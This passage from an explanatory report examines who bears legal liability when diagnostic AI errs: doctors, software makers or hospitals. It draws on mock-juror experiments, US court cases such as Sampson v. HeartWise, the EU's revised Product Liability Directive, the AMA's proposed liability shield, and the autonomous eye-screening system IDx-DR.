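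Doctors can also be at fault for following the AI. Berz considers it reasonable on its face to rely on a tool that NICE recommends, but a doctor could still be negligent for using it on a type of case it was not designed for, or for ignoring symptoms and test results that contradict it. In the taskforce's view, a doctor who doesn't understand a tool well enough may be unable to use it with reasonable care. Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* that medical defence organisations advise their members to treat AI as "just another tool" and warn that a fault in it is no defence.

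### What mock jurors think

Because so few real cases exist, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in imaginary ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) used the chemotherapy example in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In every version the dose harmed the patient, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have chosen it. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany.

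| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Rejected advice to give the usual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Participants gave doctors credit both for usual care and for following the AI. A doctor who overruled the AI to give the usual dose was rated no higher than one who accepted its unusual advice. If jurors thought the way Price and colleagues expected the law to work, doctors who gave the usual dose would have received the highest ratings whatever the AI had recommended. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint. They were more lenient than the public, but they too gave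 their lowest rating, 5.31, to the doctor who rejected advice to give the usual dose.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American result as a replication. The order of the four ratings is the same, but the gap between the highest and lowest fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, so the penalty for rejecting the AI's advice looks much less certain than it did in 2020.

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues ran a similar experiment about radiology, which they published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. In one case, read by 652 people, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, read by 682 people, a radiologist missed a cancer in the chest. Each participant read one of five versions. For the brain bleed, the results were as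 follows:

- No AI: just over 56% sided with the patient.
- The AI also missed the bleed: 50%.
- The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its normal results are wrong: about a third.
- The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed: 72.9%.
- The AI flagged it, and participants learned how many of its flags are false alarms: they judged the radiologist less harshly than when they heard only about the flag, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports.

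In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed.

With about 130 people reading each version, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, so an AI that makes the same mistake may not protect the radiologist. The rise to 72.9% is unlikely to be due to chance. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and expect it to be right, which would explain why learning its error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

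Judgments of fault also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* covers a study from March 2026 in which 282 people judged the same brain-bleed case. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% thought so. That is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's version without AI, so the extra reading may remove most of the added blame for disagreeing with the AI. It did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that departments would have to weigh the lower legal risk against the extra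 reading time.

Radiologists could also protect themselves by agreeing with the AI whenever it flags something. Grayson Baird, a co-author, worries that they will therefore order more follow-up tests, causing patients anxiety and discomfort.

Using AI could still reduce a radiologist's total risk of losing lawsuits. Suppose that radiologists without AI miss ten brain bleeds and every patient sues. At a 56% success rate, the patients would win between five and six cases. Now suppose that AI flags eight of those bleeds and the radiologists accept five of the warnings. They would still miss three flagged bleeds and two unflagged ones. At success rates of 72.9% for the flagged bleeds and 50% for the unflagged ones, the patients would win about three cases. Radiologists are more likely to lose a case when they have overruled a correct warning, but there are fewer missed bleeds to sue over, unless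 the AI also leads them to miss bleeds they would have found alone.

### How far a vignette is from a trial

Participants in these experiments read a short description on a screen, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive legal instructions from a judge, and deliberate. A judge may end a case before it reaches a jury if the doctor clearly met the standard of care. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, although causation might be the hardest part to prove in court. They kept 1,202 of the 2,291 American participants after excluding responses that didn't meet their criteria for validity.

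The chemotherapy experiments measured how reasonable participants thought a doctor's decision was, which is not the same as a verdict. Even the lowest American rating in 2023, 4.74, was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average participants leaned towards thinking a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

Most malpractice cases settle before trial, and English judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury. The experiments are still relevant to settlements in the United States, because lawyers there bargain based on what a jury would probably do. The experiments are a better guide to how AI involvement shifts opinion than to the share of patients who would win.

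### Why most overruled flags are false alarms

Most AI flags in cancer screening are wrong, even if the AI is quite accurate, because so few of the women screened have cancer. A juror who hears that the AI flagged a cancer and the radiologist dismissed the flag may assume that such flags are usually right.

Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and that an AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. In 10,000 women:

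correct flags = 60 women with cancer × 0.90 = 54

false alarms = 9,940 women without cancer × 0.10 = 994

share of flags that are false = 994 ÷ (54 + 994) = 95%

A better system would raise fewer false alarms, but they would still outnumber the cancers. AI-supported screening in the Swedish trial had a specificity of 98.5%, according to Sánchez, and about 70% of the women whom radiologists recalled still had no cancer. The share of false alarms also depends on how common the condition is among the people scanned. If 10% of emergency head scans showed a bleed, only half the flags would be false with the same 90% figures.

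Berz points out that doctors make this mistake too, and may tell a woman with a positive mammogram that she has a 90% chance of cancer when the true figure is nearer 9%. Jurors could be misled in the same way. The patient's lawyer can truthfully say that the AI wrongly flags only 10% of healthy women, and the radiologist's lawyer that 95% of its flags are wrong. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the mock-juror studies, told AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple figures such as false positive rates can strongly influence jurors. The verdict may therefore depend heavily on which figure they hear.

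The 95% does not excuse a radiologist who ignores flags. A flag raises a woman's chance of cancer from 0.6% to about 5%, which is high enough to justify a careful look. Suppose the radiologist carefully examines all 1,048 flagged mammograms and dismisses 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct flags. About five of the roughly 800 dismissed flags would be cancers, or 1 in 150. A woman whose flag is dismissed after a careful look therefore has about the same risk as the average woman before screening.

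Dismissing those flags was reasonable, but five of the women had cancer. Only these five have a reason to sue, and each can show the court a correct warning that the radiologist overruled. The court will not hear about the 795 healthy women the radiologist spared a recall unless the defence brings them up. A negligence claim should depend on whether the radiologist examined the plaintiff's mammogram properly, but jurors who know she had cancer may find it hard to judge that fairly.

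### The doctor as liability sink

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

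"Liability sink" is a similar idea about who pays. Medical Protection argues that doctors could be sued both for rejecting a correct AI result and for following a wrong one, although they have little control over the software and may barely understand how it reaches its results. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) similarly criticizes rules that rely on a doctor to review AI output, arguing that they move responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Its example is a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when the AI rates it highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's rating may lead to a needless biopsy, while overruling it means extra documentation and, if the AI was right, liability.

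The law firm JMW replies in *AI in the NHS* that letting doctors blame the software would create an "accountability vacuum", because a doctor owes the patient a duty of care and an algorithm does not. Both sides have an interest, since Medical Protection helps to defend doctors and JMW represents patients who sue them.

JMW's argument is strong on accountability. A harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened, and a doctor who must answer for a report has a reason to look at the image properly. A claim against the doctor or the hospital also spares the patient from proving a fault in software that only its maker understands.

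JMW's argument is weaker on liability. A patient needs one defendant who can pay in full, but that defendant could then recover part of the money from the AI's maker. Medical Protection and the American Medical Association both want makers to bear more of the cost. The argument also assumes that a doctor's check will catch the AI's errors, but in the Nottingham experiment described earlier, readers using AI missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed. Holding a doctor liable for an error that most careful doctors would also have missed does little for safety.

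The term "liability sink" can also exaggerate how much doctors pay. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the software's developer. A radiologist employed by an NHS hospital is therefore more likely to face a complaint or an investigation than to pay damages. American doctors face more financial risk. Sheppard told AJMC that software companies usually have little exposure in these cases, which leaves individual practitioners "holding the bag".

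Sometimes the loss falls on the patient. Clyde & Co notes that if a doctor reasonably relied on an AI result that turned out to be wrong, the doctor did not breach the duty of care and the claim against the doctor fails. The patient then has to make a case against the AI's maker or the hospital, which may be harder.

### Claims and insurance so far

Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute, found that few injury claims involving medical AI had led to a judge's opinion in the United States. NHS Resolution says that no case has yet clarified the standard of care for AI in England. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Such a claim does not establish that the AI was wrong or that anyone was negligent.

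Complaints to professional regulators are also rare. The General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025, and six more in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health managers. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which it has since closed. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so few of the complaints may involve diagnosis.

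The small numbers are only mildly reassuring. Medical Protection expects it may take years for the volume of claims to become clear, and private settlements leave little public record. A patient may also never learn that AI contributed to the diagnosis.

Evidence could disappear in the meantime. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, as Berz notes. In Medical Protection's hypothetical case, six months passed before anyone found the cancer, so a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period might have deleted the record of the AI's findings before the family made a claim. This could hurt the hospital as well as the family, because English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep. In one such case, an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required,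 so the court treated the worker's evidence about noise more favourably.

NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of a tool was in use, and doctors to document their reasons for following or overruling it. This is good protection in a single case but time-consuming in screening, where a one-minute note on each of the 800 dismissed flags in the example above would take more than 13 hours.

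NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims over AI used in NHS care, including in approved pilot projects. They also cover claims over AI that staff use without approval, provided they use it to care for NHS patients as part of their job. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. Doctors with private cover have less certainty. *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* (2026), from the law firm Browne Jacobson, advises them to tell their indemnifier which AI tools they use. Clyde & Co warns insurers about "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. A doctor with such a policy might not find out whether it covers AI until a patient has sued.

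## When do the maker and the hospital answer for an AI error?

If a doctor reasonably relied on an AI result that turned out to be wrong, the injured patient has to claim against the company that made the software or the hospital that used it. Both claims are difficult in the United States. New European Union rules will make claims against makers easier for products sold from 9 December 2026. American doctors want a law that would keep them out of many AI cases.

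### Suing the maker in the United States

Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a corrupted copy of the software at one hospital, and the maker must pay for the harm even if it took every care. A design defect affects every copy. The third kind is a failure to warn of a risk. Claims over design and warnings are closer to negligence, because the patient usually must show that the maker could reasonably have designed the product differently or given a better warning. Most complaints about AI would concern design, because every hospital with the same version has the same model.

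Software may not count as a product. Product liability law developed around cars, drugs and machines, and an influential 1998 summary of the law defines a product mainly as something tangible. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that scored defendants for bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over her son's suicide against Character Technologies, as far as they concerned the design of its chatbot app. A CT scanner with built-in AI is plainly a product, so the same model could fall under different rules depending on whether the hospital bought it inside a machine or as a download. If software is not a product, the patient can still sue the maker for negligence, but must prove that the maker was careless.

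Proving a defect is harder than proving an error. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the chemotherapy scenarios in the previous section, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, and to show that the AI caused the bad outcome. Courts have already seen similar difficulties with surgical robots. One man sued after a robot displayed error messages and his prostate operation went ahead without it. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 2010 because he had no expert to show that a defect had injured him.

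It is especially hard to prove that an alternative design would have prevented an error when the software is right most of the time. Suppose a program for detecting strokes misses 100 of 1,000, and a rival program misses 60. If those 60 were all among the 100 patients the first program missed, the rival would have caught only 40 of the 100. A patient relying on these figures could show only a 40% chance that the rival would have caught the stroke, and civil courts normally require proof that something was more likely than not. Running the patient's own scan through the rival program would be much better evidence, provided that someone has kept the right version of that program.

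Makers of drugs and medical devices also benefit from the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a maker that adequately warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient. If the instructions for a stroke program state that it often misses clots in smaller arteries, the maker can argue that it warned the right person. The rule assumes that the doctor chose the product and read the warning. But a purchasing committee may have chosen the AI program, and the instructions may have reached only the IT department. The rule is also no defense to a claim that the design itself was defective.

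Federal law can block a claim. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 stop states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the FDA's, and a successful lawsuit can count as such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the US Supreme Court held that this pre-emption protects devices that have gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. Most radiology AI reaches the market by this second route, so pre-emption is less likely to block claims over it. It is less clear whether pre-emption protects new kinds of device that the FDA authorises under special conditions, such as Paige Prostate.

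AutoPap, an older device for reading Pap smears, had premarket approval, so its maker would have had a stronger defence against a patient's lawsuit than the makers of most current chest X-ray AI. This makes some sense, since the FDA had examined AutoPap more closely. A patient can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke FDA rules and state law imposes the same duty.

### A death after a normal heart screening

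In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court considered whether a maker of screening software was liable. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reported for Axios that the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The judgment, available on Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, supports only part of that account.

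Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic belonged to two family doctors and ran a screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. The programme included up to 31 tests, among them an electrocardiogram and a limited ultrasound of the heart's main pumping chamber. Clinic staff sent the measurements to HeartWise. Its software compared them with preset protocols and labelled each one "normal" or "abnormal", and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed the results.

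The software labelled Sampson's ultrasound measurements normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. Seventeen days later he collapsed while working on a construction project at home and died the same day. An autopsy found an arrhythmia due to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

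His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors. She accused HeartWise of negligently failing to diagnose her husband and refer him to a cardiologist. The court rejected this claim, partly because the licence left those decisions to the clinic. But it accepted that a mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. It said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering the test data wrongly or for having inaccurate protocols in its software. Alicia Sampson had not alleged either mistake and had no evidence of them.

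Her own experts weakened the claim. One of them, a cardiologist, testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He added, "I'm not criticizing HeartWise." On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint, and neither expert had testified to it.

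The court gave another reason, which could matter more for AI. It classed the errors she alleged as errors of medical care, which fall under Alabama's malpractice statute. Both sides agreed that the statute did not apply to HeartWise because the company was not a healthcare provider. Because diagnosis was not its business, HeartWise could not be at fault for a misdiagnosis, even though its software had reported a dying man's heart measurements as normal.

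But the court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise, because a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to book the tests. In its brochure, HeartWise had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". One judge dissented on the fraud claim, noting that Sampson had written "Sister" when asked on the clinic's form how he had heard of it. The court also revived the negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors, because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it. It sent both claims back to the lower court without deciding whether anyone had been negligent.

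So the licence protected HeartWise from a claim that it should have done the doctors' job, but not from a claim that its software was wrong. A patient who alleged that an AI model was inaccurate, and whose expert had tested it, would have a much better case than Alicia Sampson had. But the ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and an expert would find a neural network harder to criticise than HeartWise's software, which applied fixed rules that can be read line by line.

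An earlier federal case went better for the patient. In 2022 an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Cerner, which made a hospital's software for ordering tests and monitoring. A man had suffered brain damage after gallbladder surgery, and his guardian argued that the design of the order screen had delayed the monitoring his doctor wanted. In this case the complaint was about the software itself, and an expert supported it.

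Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Florida chatbot ruling partly supports this, but it only let a case proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable. That case also had no doctor between the chatbot and its user, whereas in medicine the maker can still blame the person who signed the report.

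### Contracts that move the cost

When a patient wins a lawsuit against the maker, who finally pays matters to the doctor and the hospital, though perhaps not to the patient. Software contracts often contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses from a lawsuit. They may also cap what the maker owes its customer. Cohen warned that makers and hospitals may blame each other in court even though a contract has already shifted the liability between them.

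Suppose a patient wins $3 million, and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the maker and 40% on the hospital. Without a contract, the maker pays $1.8 million and the hospital $1.2 million. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker, the hospital may pay the whole $3 million. A cap on the maker's liability can have nearly the same effect in states where a patient can collect the full sum from either defendant. The hospital might pay $3 million and then ask the maker for its share. If the contract limits the maker's liability to one year's fees of $150,000, the hospital gets back only that amount and bears $2.85 million.

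These clauses do not bind the patient, who never signed them. But they weaken the maker's incentive to fix the software, because the jury's finding of 60% fault costs it very little. They can also leave a gap in insurance, since many liability policies exclude obligations the policyholder took on by contract. A large hospital group can negotiate, but a small radiology practice will probably have to accept the standard terms and may find out what they mean only after a patient sues.

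### What the hospital answers for

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees. But many American radiologists belong to independent groups, so a patient may have to show that the hospital itself was at fault. American courts have recognised this kind of claim since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois case about a student athlete who lost a leg after poor treatment of a fracture. In many states a hospital must now use reasonable care in choosing equipment and staff and in supervising treatment.

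A hospital that uses AI has to choose a suitable product, set it up properly and keep checking that it works. The Alabama clinic allegedly chose wrongly, because it used a programme for people in their fifties on a man of 29. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it used software developed on adults' chest films to read children's. The earlier example, in which new X-ray machines caused software to miss nodules, was a failure of monitoring. The maker was responsible for that, but the hospital knew it was replacing its machines and could have told the maker.

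Setting up the software can involve a real choice between harms. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans for suspected stroke, 100 of them have a blocked artery, and the product lets the hospital choose how sensitive it should be:

| Setting | Blocked arteries missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive (95% sensitivity, 85% specificity) | 5 | 135 |
| Less sensitive (88% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 12 | 45 |

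A hospital that chooses the less sensitive setting spares its stroke team 90 false alarms, but the AI fails to flag seven more patients it should have flagged. One of those patients could argue that the hospital had put its staff's sleep ahead of patients' safety. The hospital could reply that a team with too many false alarms stops responding quickly to real ones. That defence would be good if the hospital had written down its reasons and made sure that a radiologist read every unflagged scan within minutes, but poor if someone had changed the setting after complaints from the night shift and nobody had looked at the results.

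Enterprise liability places liability on the organisation that runs a service instead of on the individual worker, so the patient would not have to work out which person or department was at fault. The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler made the case for it in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration considered it for its health reforms. Doctors' organisations opposed it, partly because they feared that whoever paid for mistakes would want to control how doctors worked.

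The argument for holding the hospital liable is stronger with AI. The hospital chooses the product, sees the results of thousands of cases and can bargain with the maker over price and indemnities. An individual radiologist can do none of this. The patient would have one defendant able to pay, and the hospital would have a financial reason to count the software's misses. But the hospital cannot inspect or retrain the model, so it would pay for some errors that only the maker could prevent. Small hospitals might also avoid useful software because they could not afford one large claim.

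Enterprise liability has two versions. In the weaker version, the organisation pays only if someone in its service was negligent. The English health service already works roughly like this, because patients usually sue the NHS organisation and not the doctor. In the stronger version, the organisation pays even if nobody was careless. French public hospitals have this duty when defective equipment injures a patient. The EU's highest court upheld the rule in 2011, in a case about a heated mattress that burned a patient during surgery. A French hospital might therefore have to pay when a defective AI product injures a patient, if French courts treat software as equipment.

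### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes some of the obstacles American patients face. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it is built into a machine, downloaded or used online. The patient must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court may consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

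The patient may not need to prove all of this in full. The directive sets out a sequence:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the maker does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
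3. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The fourth step seems well suited to neural networks, though judges will have to decide what counts as excessive difficulty. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that a court may treat every pacemaker in a group with an abnormal risk of failure as defective, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. A patient could also make this argument about a version of an AI model that misses strokes unusually often.

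A maker cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient. It also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. In many countries it will still have a potentially powerful defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A maker might argue this about a pattern of errors that nobody had thought to look for. A missed diagnosis also does not prove a defect. If a program finds 90% of strokes, as its maker stated, and doctors reasonably accept that figure, people are not entitled to expect 100%.

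The new rules cover only products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so for years many patients will have claims over software that still comes under the 1985 directive. An update that substantially changes an older product can bring it under the new rules. EU countries have until the same date to write the new directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, and must depend on judges being able to interpret existing national law in line with it.

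The directive does little about hospitals that only use a product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove fault by the makers and users of AI, including hospitals. In February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for choosing or monitoring AI badly therefore still depends on national negligence law. The UK has left the EU, so the new directive does not apply there. UK product law dates from 1987, and it is doubtful whether it covers software sold without hardware.

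### The doctors' shield

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a plan for dividing liability. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the plan gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and use is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the plan also targets clauses that require customers to indemnify the software's maker.

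Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or technology company requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organization to answer for the resulting errors. One of its examples is an AI that bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may have no way to check.

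Some of this was in an earlier set of AMA principles, reported by Nashville Medical News, which held that whoever requires the use of AI should bear the liability and that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its misdiagnoses. But a statutory shield goes further than the association's position in November 2023, when, according to HIT Consultant, it wanted doctors' liability to be limited in a way that "adheres to current legal approaches".

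Larson's theory of market closure predicted something close to the AMA's position, in which doctors keep the sole right to sign but ask makers to share the cost of mistakes. In the 1990s, by contrast, doctors' organisations resisted moving liability to institutions because they feared losing control. They may still lose some, because a hospital that pays for AI errors may want to decide when a radiologist can overrule the software. But the AMA's position is more than self-interest, since careful readers in the experiments often missed what the AI had missed.

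How far the shield protects doctors would depend on how courts read the words "as intended". Nearly all assistive AI comes with instructions for the doctor to examine the case independently. A radiologist who skims a scan because the AI found nothing has not followed those instructions, so under a strict reading the shield would not apply in the cases where automation bias does most harm. A court that read the words loosely might protect any radiologist who opened the right program and looked at the screen.

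A loose reading could leave the patient with nobody to sue, the "accountability vacuum" that JMW, the patients' law firm, warned about. The maker would say that it had warned the doctor, as the learned intermediary rule requires, and the doctor would invoke the shield. Compulsory insurance does not solve this, because an insurer pays only if its customer is liable. To protect patients, a law that shielded doctors would also have to make it easier to win claims against makers, perhaps by adopting the European presumptions.

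Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring performance, because many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. This argument is fair when applied to the model but weaker when applied to its results, since a hospital can count the strokes a system missed last month without understanding its neural network. Some causes of missed strokes, such as a new scanner, are also easier to see from inside the hospital.

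AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has concentrated on regulation. It wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. In Alabama, HeartWise offered a maker's view of liability, comparing its software to an X-ray or a blood pressure monitor, a tool whose results doctors interpret with their own judgement. The comparison fits software that reports a measurement better than software that labels a result "normal", because that label is already an interpretation.

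### Who pays for a missed stroke?

A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with slurred speech and a weak arm. She has a scan of the arteries in her head and neck. Triage software is supposed to alert the stroke team to a blocked artery, but no alert appears. Two hours pass before doctors recognise the blockage and remove the clot, and she is left paralysed on one side. Assume for now that she can prove that faster treatment would have prevented this. Who pays depends on what went wrong:

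- Bad update: the maker's latest update caused the software to miss clots that the previous version had caught. The radiologist read the scan correctly when it reached the top of the queue.
- Bad set-up: the hospital installed a new scanner and forgot to connect it to the software.
- Bad reading: the software was as accurate as its maker had stated. The radiologist opened the scan at once, saw no alert and overlooked an obvious clot.

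| Rules | Bad update | Bad set-up | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States now | The maker, if she proves a defect; perhaps also the hospital, if it should have noticed | The hospital | The radiologist's insurer, or the hospital as employer |
| United States with the AMA's shield | The same | The hospital | The radiologist's insurer if "as intended" requires a proper reading; otherwise possibly nobody |
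| Enterprise liability | The hospital under the stronger version, which may then claim from the maker | The hospital | The hospital |
| EU under the new directive | The maker, without proof of carelessness | The hospital, under national law | The hospital or radiologist, under national law |
| England | The maker, if the 1987 law covers the software or she proves negligence | The NHS | The NHS |

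In any jurisdiction, a claim against the maker is strongest when the error comes from a bad update. The previous version is a ready-made alternative design, and an expert can run the woman's scan through both versions. An American court can order the maker to hand over the old version, but she first has to learn that there was an update, and the maker might no longer have a working copy. In the EU, the court would presume a defect if the maker ignored an order to disclose its records.

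The shield matters only when there is a case against the radiologist. It makes no difference to the bad update or the bad set-up, because the radiologist did nothing wrong in either.

Her biggest problem may be proving the assumption that faster treatment would have prevented her disability. Suppose that 50 in 100 such patients recover their independence with prompt treatment and 35 in 100 do so after a two-hour delay. The delay harms 15 of the 65 who end up disabled, or 23%. If she cannot show that she is one of those 15, she would more likely than not have been disabled anyway, and under the ordinary rule of proof she loses against the radiologist, the hospital and the maker. Some American states would compensate her for the lost chance of recovery. In the EU, she could argue that disability is typical of a missed stroke alert and ask the court to presume the causal link, but the maker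 could cite the same 23% in reply.

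## Who answers when AI reports a result with no doctor reading it?

When software issues a result alone, a patient cannot accuse a radiologist of reading the image carelessly, because no radiologist read it. That leaves the software's maker and the hospital or clinic that let it report alone to answer for a mistake. Regulators have now allowed software to do this for retinal photographs, chest X-rays, skin lesions and mammograms, and two of the makers have taken opposite positions on who should pay for a mistake.

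### An eye test whose maker accepts liability

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), an AI system that lets a primary care clinic test for the condition without an eye specialist. The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff invented it and founded the company that sells it, now called Digital Diagnostics.

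A member of the clinic's staff photographs both retinas, and IDx-DR checks the quality of the pictures. As Retinal Physician described at the time, the software then reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that the test is negative and should be repeated in 12 months. It is authorised for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. According to its developers, IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. AutoPap had been setting aside normal smears since 1998, but people still had to diagnose the abnormal ones. IDx-DR issues positive results as well.

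The main evidence comes from Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software identified 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The reading centre's grades were missing for 40 people, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

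The 25 people the software missed would have had another test a year later. People with other eye diseases had less protection. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. An eye specialist examining the same patients might have mentioned the enlarged cup, but the software was built to check for only one disease.

The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the product, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Still, *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had any AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. The current share may be higher, because a dedicated US payment code arrived only in 2021.

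In its contracts, Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for the software's performance, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". Imaging Technology News reported that the company had bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. A clinic would still answer for its own mistakes, such as photographing the wrong patient or never sending a referral after a positive result.

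Other makers might hesitate to accept liability because claims could take up much of a test's price. *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, an early report by Robeznieks for the American Medical Association's news service, put that price at $30 to $50. Suppose the maker charges $40 and one test in 100,000 leads to a successful claim for $200,000. Liability then costs the maker $2 per test. At one claim in 10,000 tests, it costs $20, half the price. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the patient is due back in a year, so successful claims should be rare. A company whose AI reports scans as free of cancer takes a bigger risk.

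### Normal chest X-rays

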